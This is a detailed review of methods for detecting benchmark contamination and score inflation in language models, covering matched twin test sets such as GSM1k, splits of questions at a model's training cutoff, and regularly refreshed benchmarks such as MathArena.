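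Still, if the old and new items differ visibly, a score gap between them has several possible explanations. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) points out that a lower score on GSM1k is consistent with memorised items, imperfect matching and a habit of solving problems in GSM8K's style. GSM8K has thousands of public training problems, written by the same people as its test items. A developer may legitimately train on them, and the model may then pick up quirks of phrasing that the people who wrote GSM1k in 2024 did not share. It would then score lower on GSM1k even if it had never seen a GSM8K test item. Testing models from before GSM8K's release cannot reveal this problem, because those models never trained on GSM8K's style.

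Braun therefore recommends training a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their text, without using the model under test, before anyone interprets a gap. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching has probably worked. If it does well, the features it relies on most show how the sets differ, and an evaluator can check whether those features are related to difficulty.

### Calibrating on older models

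The correction for difficulty was weak in both studies. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX 20B on GSM8K, which came out in 2021, and on GSM1k, and found little difference between the sets. But the largest GPT-2 solved 0.9% of GSM8K and 0.7% of GSM1k, too few problems to compare the sets' difficulty reliably.

The human comparison helps somewhat more. Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, with standard deviations of about 1. If anything, GSM1k looks slightly easier. But with so few people, the difference of 0.29 problems has a margin of error of about 0.8, nearly a fifth of the average score. The comparison also measured speed under time pressure, which is not the same as accuracy.

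A slight difference in difficulty between the two tests matters when the score gap is small. Claude models scored higher on GSM1k than on GSM8k, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that GSM1k is slightly easier. If it is, every published gap is slightly too small, including those that appear to be zero.

On TruthfulQA, the weakness was the wide margins of error. Taken at face value, the Davinci-002 result of −3.3 ± 8.0 is consistent with a true difference in difficulty of up to 11 points, as large as the gap the study reports for GPT-4. The tighter GPT-NeoX result is consistent with a difference of about 4 points. Together, the two results make it unlikely that difficulty explains the largest gaps, though it could still account for several points of any one of them.

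### What the two studies found in 2024

Both studies describe models that developers have long since replaced. Zhang and colleagues scored 63 of them. The last column of the table gives the gap under a second prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap in points | Gap with the second prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
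| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 91.4% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

The largest drop was 8 points, according to the last version of the paper, which Zhang and colleagues posted on 22 November 2024. A figure of 13 points also circulates, and it comes from early versions, the first of which they posted on 1 May 2024. Haimes and colleagues repeated it that September, citing the third version.

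Seventeen of the 63 models scored significantly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K at the 5% level, and two scored significantly higher. Without inflation, chance would produce one or two in each direction. These counts use the published z-scores because the paper's p-values, though labeled two-tailed, match a one-tailed test. Some GSM8K scores were therefore inflated, and this was common among small open models.

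Zhang and colleagues also found that inflation was concentrated in certain model families. All six of Microsoft's Phi models scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, as did nine of the ten models that Mistral itself released (all but Mistral Large). The pattern is weaker under the second prompt, where the average gap falls from 3.8 to 2.3 points for Phi and from 2.3 to 0.9 for Mistral. For individual models, the choice of prompt affects the gap about as much as inflation does. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model scored 3 points higher on GSM1k than on GSM8K under the first prompt, but 6 points lower under the second. This happened because under the first prompt it rarely gave its answers in the format the marking program expected, and scored only 19% on GSM8K.

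A large gap did not mean that a model could not reason. Math-Shepherd, with the second-largest gap, still solved three-quarters of the new problems.

To test whether memorised items were behind the gaps, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each open model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions, which should be higher for models that had trained on it. Models with larger gaps did tend to assign higher probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report the strength of this link as 0.36, but describe it as a rank correlation in one place and as its square, Spearman's r², in another. If 0.36 is the square, the probabilities account for 36% of the variation in the ranking of gaps. If it is the correlation, they account for only 13%. The other statistics fit the lower figure better. The p-value is 0.03, whereas a correlation of 0.6 across a few dozen models would give a far smaller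 one, and Kendall's τ, a related measure, is only 0.29.

Some models were exceptions. Two versions of Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test text the lowest and highest probabilities of all the models, yet had about the same gap. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a relatively low probability despite its large gap. Its developers had trained it with a second model that grades each reasoning step, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K's solutions leaked through that grader. The Llemma models showed hardly any gap, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K items in the training data. Contamination is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. Other likely causes are training on similar problems and choosing the model version that scores best on GSM8K.

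Haimes and colleagues found larger gaps, including in leading models. They tested 20 models on the original misconception questions and on their own set, rotating the order of the answer options and asking each question at least five times. Some scores were inflated by as much as 16 points. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. They compared these three gaps with results from another group's earlier test, which hid one wrong answer option and asked the model to reproduce it word for word. GPT-3.5 did so for 10% of questions, GPT-4 for 12% and Mistral 7B for 15%. That is hard to do without having seen the benchmark, so it was probably in all three models' training data. But the model that recalled the most had the smallest gap, and three models are too few to show how recall relates to the size of the gap.

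The paper concludes that developers "will game evaluations" unless somebody oversees them. Its definition of gaming includes any process that leads to a gap between scores and practical performance, even an accidental leak, and such a gap cannot show intent.

### Why leading models showed almost no gap on GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues propose two explanations for the small gaps at the frontier. Strong models may reason well enough to solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Or their developers may have kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully. The choice matters, because on the first account the same models could still have inflated scores on harder tests. Each explanation leads to different predictions:

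| Check | If strong reasoning hides the exposure | If the training data are clean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the model recite GSM8K test items? | Yes | No |
| Do smaller models with the same training data show a gap? | Yes | No |
| Does the model show a gap on a twin of a test that it finds hard? | Yes | No, if the developer cleaned that test's items out too |
| Does the model show a gap where reasoning cannot supply the answer? | Yes | No, with the same proviso |

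Zhang and colleagues lean toward reasoning because of the second check. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. Llama 3 shows the same pattern, with a gap of 6.2 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.4 at 70 billion. Both comparisons are less certain than they look. The gaps for Mistral Large and Mistral Medium differ by 3.6 points, with a margin of error of about 4 if their errors are unrelated. The larger Llama's drop is about a quarter of the smaller one's in percentage points but about half in log-odds, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

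TruthfulQA offers some evidence on the last check. Reasoning can help a model work out the cost of guitar strings, but not whether a popular belief about history is false. The reasoning account therefore predicts a larger gap on TruthfulQA than on GSM8K, and GPT-4's gap was 11.1 points on TruthfulQA and almost zero on GSM8K. The same pattern could appear if its developer had removed GSM8K from the training data but missed TruthfulQA, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

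Later work gives good reason not to assume that training data is free of test items, at least for open models. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applied a contamination detector to four small open models and flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K items. The detector flagged none when the researchers kept the wording and numbers but redefined the arithmetic operators, which changes the solutions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) reported that some base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers from public benchmarks. Neither result covers the closed models that had the smallest gaps in 2024.

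A controlled experiment could decide between the two. Researchers would train models of several sizes on the same text, with a random half of the GSM8K test items mixed in, and compare accuracy on the included and omitted halves. If the advantage on the included half fades as the models get better at arithmetic, reasoning ability is masking the effect of exposure. If it persists in models that solve most fresh problems, the training data of the leading models of 2024 was probably free of test items. The experiment would need many items, since a model that solves 95% of the omitted half can score at most 5 points higher on the included half.

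The study may also have missed real gaps. Its marking program accepted only answers in the expected form. When Scale AI's *Math* leaderboard later had people pick out the final answers by hand, Claude 3 Opus scored 95.2% on GSM1k instead of 82.4%. Most of the errors the program had counted against it were therefore probably errors of form, which could easily hide a gap of one or two points. If GSM1k is also slightly easier and has fewer faulty items, the true gaps for frontier models could be a few points larger than the published ones, though they could still be zero.

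### What became of GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues kept all but 50 GSM1k problems private so that the test would not leak as GSM8K had. They promised to publish the full set once three open models from different lineages reached 95%, or by a fixed date, which was the end of 2025 in the paper's first version and June 2025 in its last. Scale AI appears to have published it early. Its *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face holds a test set of questions and answers that seems to date from the first months of 2025. The page's licence field is empty, although the paper had promised the permissive MIT licence. That may be why Braun, in August 2026, still treated the problems as ones other researchers may not redistribute.

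Newer models soon scored close to 100%. On the hand-marked leaderboard, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with 96.6%, followed by the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 95.7% and Llama 3.1 405B with 95.6%. The leaderboard has no GSM8K scores marked in the same way, so readers can't use it to compute the gap between the two tests, though scores this high would have left little room for one. Scale AI retired the leaderboard in January 2025.

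Publication also ended GSM1k's use as a fresh set for newer models, which is easy to overlook. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used GSM1k to investigate why SDAR-Chat, a family of general chat models, sometimes beat the paper's own reasoning models on GSM8K. The chat models scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the researchers took this as a sign of contamination. They described GSM1k as having "zero possibility of appearing in existing training corpora", but that was no longer a safe assumption, because GSM1k had apparently been public for a year or so. If SDAR-Chat had trained on some of it, the true gap was larger than the measured one. Retro-Misconceptions stopped being fresh for new models earlier, because parts of it were online from the start of 2024. Haimes and colleagues vouch for it only for models with a training cutoff before then.

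Researchers in 2025 and 2026 seem to have reused GSM1k rather than commission new twin sets. Braun still calls it the clearest example of a commissioned twin and notes that most benchmarks have none. The tests on which developers now compete have no comparable human-written set, so the twin-set evidence on score inflation effectively ends with the models of 2024.

Braun proposes that benchmark authors set aside a random part of the items when they first write them, and release that part separately or on request. Because the split is random, the two parts differ in difficulty only by chance. With such a set-aside test, Zhang and colleagues would not have had to match steps and answer sizes. Recht and colleagues had looked for one but found none.

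## Comparing questions from before and after a model's training cutoff

A twin set is expensive to write, and the best-known ones only cover models up to 2024. However, some sources publish new questions continually, such as a programming contest site that releases new, dated problems every week. If a model's training cutoff falls in the middle of that series, its training data could include the earlier problems but not the later ones. Evaluators can then use the later problems as fresh equivalent items without commissioning any.

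### The procedure

1. Collect dated items from a single source, so that the style and the marking rule stay the same.
2. Split them at the model's training cutoff, with a window of equal length on each side.
3. Test the model with web access off, and subtract its score on the later items from its score on the earlier ones.
4. Repeat with models that have other cutoffs, including at least one whose cutoff lies outside the whole period.
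5. Repeat the split at dates that are not the model's cutoff.

Suppose a model with a cutoff at the end of March solves 60% of the problems published in the six months before the cutoff and 48% of those published in the six months after. The 12-point fall could come from contamination, or the later problems could be harder. A second model, whose cutoff is a year later and which could therefore have trained on all the problems, solves 70% of the earlier ones and 65% of the later ones. By this comparison, difficulty accounts for 5 points of the first model's fall and contamination for the other 7.

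This is the difficulty correction from the twin-set method, except that the comparison model may have seen all the items instead of none, which introduces a small bias. People have had longer to copy the older problems, so contamination may account for part of the second model's 5-point fall. Subtracting the full 5 points would then understate the first model's contamination.

The last two steps work because harder problems and contamination cause scores to drop at different dates. If a site began setting harder problems in April, every model's score would drop on problems published from April onward. A drop due to contamination comes at each model's own training cutoff.

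### The first studies

In March 2023, Horace He reported an informal test in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten of the easiest problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, and none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed with a formal study, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, which they published the next year as *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, on 8,116 Codeforces problems and 837 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a program.

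Neither model solved any of the 72 Project Euler puzzles from after the cutoff. The researchers asked for only the final number, without code, which is very hard to work out but easy to give if the model has memorized it.

For Codeforces, they also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub, as a rough measure of how many copies a model might have been trained on. They then fitted an equation that uses a problem's difficulty and GitHub count to predict the share of its test cases that the model's program would pass. The table shows how much the odds of passing a test case (passes divided by failures) rose with each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the GitHub count.

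| Model | Problems from before the cutoff | Problems from after the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 4.5% (3.9 to 5.1) | 0.0% (−1.4 to 1.4) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.5% (1.9 to 3.1) | 1.4% (−0.2 to 3.0) |

This is better evidence than a plain fall in scores. If problems got harder after 2021, later scores would fall, but there is no obvious reason popular problems would stop being easier than obscure ones. The effect is modest, though. If the logarithm is natural, a problem with 100 times as many mentions had about 22% higher odds of passing, enough to raise a pass rate from 50% to 55%.

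The fitted equations also give a rough estimate of the drop, assuming that difficulty entered as the logarithm of the site's rating, as the coefficients suggest. Leaving GitHub mentions aside, GPT-4 would pass about 71% of the test cases for the easiest problems from before the cutoff and 47% for equally easy ones from after it. For very hard problems, rated 2,500, it would pass about 13% in both periods.

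The margins of error are too narrow, because the equation treats each test case as a separate trial, and some problems have more than 500 test cases. When Roberts and colleagues used only the sample cases printed with each problem, they found the same pattern for GPT-4 with wider margins. The estimates were 4.4% (2.5 to 6.4) before the cutoff and −0.2% (−3.6 to 3.3) after it. They also tested memory directly by asking the models to recall problem titles. This test did not support the main result, because success did not depend on the GitHub count in either period.

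Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, compared older and newer datasets rather than older and newer items from one source. They tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, such as judging whether a film review is positive. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was older than the model's training data, and in 56 it was newer. Models beat the strategy of always giving the most common label significantly more often on the older datasets.

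Datasets can differ in difficulty, so Li and Flanigan checked whether newer ones were harder or easier. In published results for smaller models trained on each task in the ordinary way, they found no relation between scores and the dataset's year of release (R² = 0.001). Between two successive versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which is also hard to explain by difficulty.

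Li and Flanigan's best-known figure comes from the newer datasets. After they excluded five pairings in which the model could produce training examples for the task, only 1 of the remaining 51 significantly beat the simple strategy. This figure probably overstates how much the models owed to contamination, because half of the 56 newer pairings, by the dates in the paper, belong to the four models with the oldest training data, which were weak at most things. Li and Flanigan also use "contamination" more broadly than most researchers. They include a task's training examples, which a developer may legitimately use, so their result covers benchmark-specific tuning as well as leaked test items.

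### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a coding benchmark built from problems with known release dates. The version in the paper has 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, nearly all from the contest sites LeetCode and AtCoder. The researchers tested 52 models, giving each ten attempts at every problem and counting an attempt as correct only if the program passed every test.

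Three families of models fell at about the time one would expect:

- DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model went from about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 to about 0% on those from September, the month DeepSeek released it. The version tuned to follow instructions also fell sharply after August.
- GPT-4o fell on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onward, which matches its stated cutoff.
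- Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall.

LeetCode supplied about 18 problems a month, so a monthly score near 50% has a margin of error of about 23 points. DeepSeek's fall is much too large to be due to chance. Codestral's 8.2-point fall could be, because the margin of error on that difference is up to about 9 points if the problems were spread evenly over the 13 months.

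Scores fell mainly on LeetCode and stayed fairly level on AtCoder. This counts against the idea that the models simply became worse at newer problems. It fits contamination if solutions to LeetCode problems, which many people study for job interviews, spread more widely online. But LeetCode could also have made its contests harder, and only the comparison between models with different cutoffs can show whether it did.

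Zhang and Stadie later made this comparison formally, using 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. They measured how each model's score changed between problems from the 160 days before its cutoff and those from the 160 days after, then subtracted the change for models with 2025 cutoffs, which could have trained on every problem. GPT-4o's score fell 9.0 points more than those models' scores at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Both drops were statistically significant, and neither model had a significant drop at any of the five other dates they tested. One estimate at those other dates was larger, at 12.8 points, but it came from the very end of the series and had a very large margin of error.

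The same test found no clear contamination in newer models.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Extra fall at the cutoff, in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | July 2024 | 5.1 | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to 7.5 |

The intervals for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 do not rule out inflation of 7 points. GPT-5's negative result shows that the correction failed. Contamination at the cutoff would not produce a negative result, so the change in the problems must have affected GPT-5 and the comparison models differently. This 12-point error makes estimates of 9 points in the opposite direction harder to trust, although the falls for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did occur at the right dates.

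### Questions that show no fall

The contest problems in these studies appeared online word for word. *Test of Time* (2026) instead examines questions written by a language model. The researchers collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from the preprint site arXiv, dated May 2023 to June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from these papers into questions that have one definite answer and take more than five steps to solve. A second model filtered the questions and people removed 47 bad ones, leaving 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers.

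The study covered eight models, two from each of four developers, with training cutoffs from October 2023 to January 2025. Web crawls commonly include arXiv, so the models had probably trained on many of the papers from before their cutoffs. If that had helped them, their scores should have been lower on questions from later papers, but most were higher.

| Model | Change after the cutoff, physics | Change after the cutoff, mathematics |
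| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | +4.4 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +5.1 | +1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +5.9 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.4 | −5.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +2.5 | +4.1 |
| o3-mini | +4.9 | −3.5 |
| o4-mini | +3.7 | +1.6 |

The 16 changes average a rise of 2.19 points, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 3.78. That interval is too narrow because all eight models answered the same questions. The later questions may also have been easier, since the researchers suggest that the growing number of arXiv papers may include more trivial ones. They did not subtract a comparison model's change, so a general rise could hide a small advantage on the older papers.

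They then made a different kind of question from the same papers by blanking out five important terms in an abstract and asking the model to fill them in. This time, scores fell after the cutoff. Scores fell more on a second set, which used papers from an earlier benchmark called RealMath.

| Papers | Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
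| RealMath | GPT-4o mini | 33.9% | 30.0% | −3.8 |
| RealMath | Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1% | 42.9% | −5.3 |
| RealMath | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.1% | 41.5% | −3.5 |
| The new set | o4-mini | 49.7% | 49.0% | −0.7 |
| The new set | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.0% | 37.7% | −2.3 |
| The new set | Llama 4 Scout | 34.2% | 32.7% | −1.5 |

The falls on the new set are weak evidence. The set covers 400 papers, or about 2,000 blanks. Even if all the blanks were independent, the margin of error would be around 4 points, which is larger than any of the three falls. The RealMath falls are bigger and more consistent, but they involve different models and different papers. The cleanest comparison, between the two kinds of question on the same papers, therefore relies on the smallest differences. Scores could also fall without memorisation if recent abstracts use newer terms that are harder for a model with an older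 cutoff to guess.

The test on LiveCodeBench is more directly relevant to public benchmarks. The researchers had o4-mini rewrite 400 of its problems, changing the names, setting and test case values but not the solution method. GPT-4o and GPT-4 scored lower on original problems from after their training cutoffs than on earlier ones, but their scores showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

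Rewording the questions reduced the fall less in a third test, which used multiple-choice questions about dated news events from Wikipedia. GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and GPT-4's fall of 1.0 points became a rise of 2.8. But GPT-4o mini's fall, the largest on the original questions, shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0.

Finally, the researchers tested whether a model's answers could be traced to the source papers. They used OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public, and picked 40 arXiv papers from that data. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much the model's probability of giving an answer would change if a particular training document had slightly more weight in training. Among 10,000 training documents, the source paper ranked first in influence for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the model-written ones. It ranked in the top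 three for 100% and 25%, respectively.

### Does rewording hide contamination or remove its effect?

These results can be read in two ways. Rewording may hide contamination, so that models still benefit from having trained on the source but the date split no longer detects it. Alternatively, contamination may help only with items that nearly match the training text, in which case scores on reworded questions don't fall after the cutoff because they aren't inflated before it.

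On both readings, the models probably saw the papers, but the readings differ on whether scores on the reworded questions are too high. If rewording hides contamination, a flat result on rewritten questions doesn't rule out inflated scores, and evaluators should run date splits only on items in their original wording. If rewording removes the effect of contamination, a flat result means the scores are not inflated, and rewriting old items with a language model is an easy way to make fresh ones.

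A date split directly measures a model's advantage on older questions, so an advantage can stay hidden only if something offsets it or it is too small to detect. Both are plausible for the arXiv questions. Later papers may have yielded easier questions, and training on a theorem once may not help much. In the controlled training experiments described earlier, a single copy of a test item raised scores by only about 1 point.

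The strict form of the other reading, that only near-verbatim items benefit, conflicts with experiments that deliberately contaminated models. Xiao and Cheng analysed models that had trained on paraphrases of test questions. These models scored about 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on newly written questions. They scored only about 9 points lower on the original wording, which they had never seen, than on the paraphrases, so nearly three-quarters of the advantage (about 24 points) carried over. In the CleanScore experiment, scores rose by 15 points on the trained wording and 8.5 points on fresh versions of the questions.

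Those models trained intensively on a small set of items, which probably exaggerates how much carries over from ordinary web text. Still, their results and GPT-4o mini's remaining fall on the news questions suggest that rewording weakens the advantage without reliably removing it. The influence rankings are compatible with this. The 17.5% rate is far below 77.5%, but well above the 1 in 10,000 chance that a document picked at random would rank first. However, the rankings can't show whether the paper helped the model answer correctly, and a paper might rank highly just because it is on the same topic as the question.

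Comparing scores on reworded questions from before and after the cutoff is therefore likely to understate inflation in the original benchmark. Similar scores for the two periods are only weak evidence that the model did not train on the material. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the source documents and one without, and give both copies the original and the reworded questions.

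### How a date split can mislead

Several problems can make scores fall after the cutoff when there is no contamination, or hide a fall that contamination caused. Most of these problems leave a recognisable pattern in the scores.

| Problem | Effect on the measured fall | How it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cutoff is vague or wrong | Smaller, or spread out | Scores drop at some other date, or slide over several months |
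| Later fine-tuning used newer material | Smaller | Scores stay high past the stated cutoff, and widely copied items remain easier |
| The items get harder or easier | Larger or smaller | Models with other cutoffs change on the same date |
| Items circulated before their official date | Smaller | A few supposedly new items or datasets have oddly high scores |
| The model knows less about recent events | Larger | Scores also fall among items that all postdate the cutoff |

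Developers vary in how well they document training cutoffs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code written by language models, found no cutoff in the documentation it examined for DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot models. When a developer had not published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues used the model's release date, which is usually too late and so causes clean problems to be classed as contaminated. Asking the model for its cutoff is not a good alternative. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models about dated events and finding where the quality of the answers drops. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4 was late 2024, consistent with the company's stated cutoff of November 2024, but the model's own answer was November 2023.

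Even when the cutoff date is correct, the change in performance there can be blurred, because people keep writing about an event or contest for months and a model has seen relatively little about whatever came just before its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie point out that this shrinks the drop at the cutoff, and that larger effects may appear at earlier dates.

Later fine-tuning can add months of newer material to a model's training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives the example of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose main training data runs to September 2025 and whose later training data runs to May 2026. Splitting questions at the first date would count eight months of possibly contaminated questions as fresh. GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on Codeforces may show a mild case of this problem. The link between its results and a problem's mentions on GitHub weakened after the cutoff but did not clearly vanish,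 and Roberts and colleagues suggest that later training had exposed the model to newer problems.

Items can also reach a developer before their official release. Li and Flanigan noticed that later GPT-3 versions did unusually well on FOMC, a financial dataset from 2023, although the models' training data supposedly ended in 2021. The dataset's creators had tested GPT-3 models on it before publishing it, and OpenAI may have trained on the items they sent. The models could also produce examples of the task on request, which supports this explanation.

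The last problem in the table mainly affects questions about the world. Zhang and Stadie gave five recent models forecasting questions that were all settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. They split each model's questions at the middle date. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half, by 0.044 to 0.061 on a scale of squared forecasting error. Someone using an ordinary date split would have mistaken this for contamination. The likely cause is that a model's training data is more useful for predicting events in the months just after its cutoff than events a year later. When they limited all five models to questions from the same short period, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

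They also prove that an evaluator cannot separate this effect from contamination using scores alone, however many questions the evaluator adds. The evaluator needs outside information, such as a comparison model or a reliable cutoff at which to look for a sudden jump. Zhang and Stadie did find such a jump for GPT-5.5, using forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. The jump was 0.078 at the model's December 2025 cutoff, but the estimate uses only 60 questions from before that date, and jumps at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048.

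Dropping every question from before the cutoff avoids the comparison but leaves few questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models' rankings on 208 forecasting questions had a correlation of only 0.53 with their rankings on 94 clean ones. Claude Opus fell from second to ninth. The researchers attribute the changes to contamination. Some of the difference is probably luck, since a score of 70% on 94 questions has a margin of error of about 9 points, and 46 of the 94 were new questions that weren't in the original 208.

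The shortage is worse for the newest models. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists the stated cutoffs of Anthropic's current models and Grok 4.7 as June 2026, so by early December there are only about five months of problems published after the cutoff. At 40 problems a month, LiveCodeBench's rate in its first year, that would be about 200 problems. If a model solves 80% of them, an evaluator could reliably detect only a drop of about 8 percentage points or more from its score on older problems, even with an unlimited supply of older problems.

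## Using new exams and regularly refreshed benchmarks

A date split leaves few fresh questions for the newest models. A live benchmark adds or replaces items on a schedule, so every new model eventually faces items newer than itself. It needs four things:

1. A source that keeps producing problems, such as an annual exam or a site where programmers fix bugs.
2. A schedule for turning those problems into a new edition of the benchmark.
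3. Tests that run soon after the items appear, before developers can train on them.
4. A flag on the score of any model released after the items, since it may have seen them.

Each edition loses validity after release, like any other public benchmark. But a series lets an evaluator compare a model's score on an edition it may have seen with its score on one it can't have seen.

### AIME 2024 against AIME 2025

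In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each event. Contest organisers write new problems every year and check them for originality. The paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions, and fees to model providers came to about $2,000. For most contests, each model answers every problem four times, and its score is the average.

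Many of the highest scores are flagged. Grok 4, for example, scored 90.8% on AIME 2025 but came out in July 2025, five months after the exam.

AIME consists of two 15-problem papers a year for strong American high-school students. To look for inflation, Balunovic and colleagues compared each model's score on the 2024 exam, which had been online for a year, with its score on the 2025 one. They corrected for difficulty using the students' results, which leaks do not affect because students see each exam for the first time when they take it. For example, if the top tenth of students scored at least 60% in 2024 and at least 50% in 2025, a model that scores 50% on the 2025 exam should score about 60% on the 2024 one. A 2024 score of 75% would be 15 points higher than expected.

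Many models were 10 to 20 points above the line on AIME. QwQ-Preview-32B, an open model that solved 33% of the 2025 problems, was about 40 points above it. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Balunovic and colleagues suggest this is because HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data.

They attribute the excess to contamination, which they define broadly to include choosing settings or model versions by their benchmark scores. The comparison can't separate these causes. It also assumes that an exam that is harder for students is harder for models to the same degree. This is only roughly true, since the models solved 69% of number theory problems on average but 49% of combinatorics problems. But a different mix of topics is unlikely to explain the result. AIME 2025 had nine combinatorics problems, and replacing three of them with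 number theory would raise an average model's score on the 30-problem exam by only 2 percentage points.

The small number of problems is a more serious limitation. For a model scoring near 80%, *MathArena* gives a margin of error of about 7 points, but this treats the four answers to each of 30 problems as 120 independent results. Accounting for the choice of problems, with difficulty evenly spread as in the earlier example, makes the margin about 10 points for one exam and 14 for the difference between two exams. A single model could therefore be 10 points above the line by chance, but 40 points is far beyond the margin.

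The fact that many models were above the line doesn't establish a general inflation either, because they all took the same two exams, and any quirk in those exams could affect them all. Comparing models with one another avoids this problem, since a quirk should affect similar models similarly. By that test, there is strong evidence that QwQ-Preview-32B's score was inflated, and weaker evidence that scores in general were inflated by 10 to 20 points.

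A new exam can also contain problems similar to ones already online. Balunovic and colleagues used OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web, and found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and of one HMMT 2025 problem. The first AIME problem resembles a Quora question about when *b* + 7 divides 9*b* + 7. Most of the eight were easy, and the researchers concluded that the overlap did not affect the overall results. If it did help some models, their 2025 scores were inflated too, and the comparison with 2024 understates the inflation in the 2024 scores.

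### AIME in 2026

Balunovic and colleagues correctly expected answer-only contests to saturate, possibly as early as 2026. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a May 2026 paper on MathArena's expansion, reports that GPT-5.5, the best model tested, scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT February 2026. A model that scores 97% on a new exam can score at most 3 points higher on an old one, so AIME can no longer reveal much score inflation in leading models.

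For the same reason, Vals AI's *AIME* (2026) leaderboard, which combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, no longer adds new models. In April 2026 its top twelve entries scored between 95.4% and 98.1%, a spread of less than two questions out of 60.

The exams are still useful for smaller models. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, used HMMT 2026 as a fresh test for models whose training data predates the contest. The problems had been public for seven months by then, so whether they were fresh depended on each model's training cutoff.

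MathArena has retired all the contests from its first paper except Project Euler, which publishes a new problem each week. Some of the replacements use questions drawn from research papers. For ArXivMath, a language model drafts about 200 questions a month from the abstracts of new mathematics papers. Software removes those whose answers follow from earlier work, and people review the rest, leaving about 30. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the 103 questions from January to April 2026, which leaves room to compare stronger models.

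However, ArXivMath may be a poor way to measure decay. In the *Test of Time* study, scores on questions of this kind did not fall after the cutoff. If the same is true of ArXivMath, similar scores on its old and new editions would not show that other benchmarks remain valid.

### LiveBench, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live

Three other live benchmarks cover broader skills or programming. The last column gives each benchmark's latest update confirmed by dated evidence, because actual updates may not follow the published schedule.

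| Benchmark | Source of new items | Planned refresh | Number of items | Latest confirmed update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveBench | Recent information and datasets | Complete replacement every six months | Varies by edition | None confirmed for 2026 |
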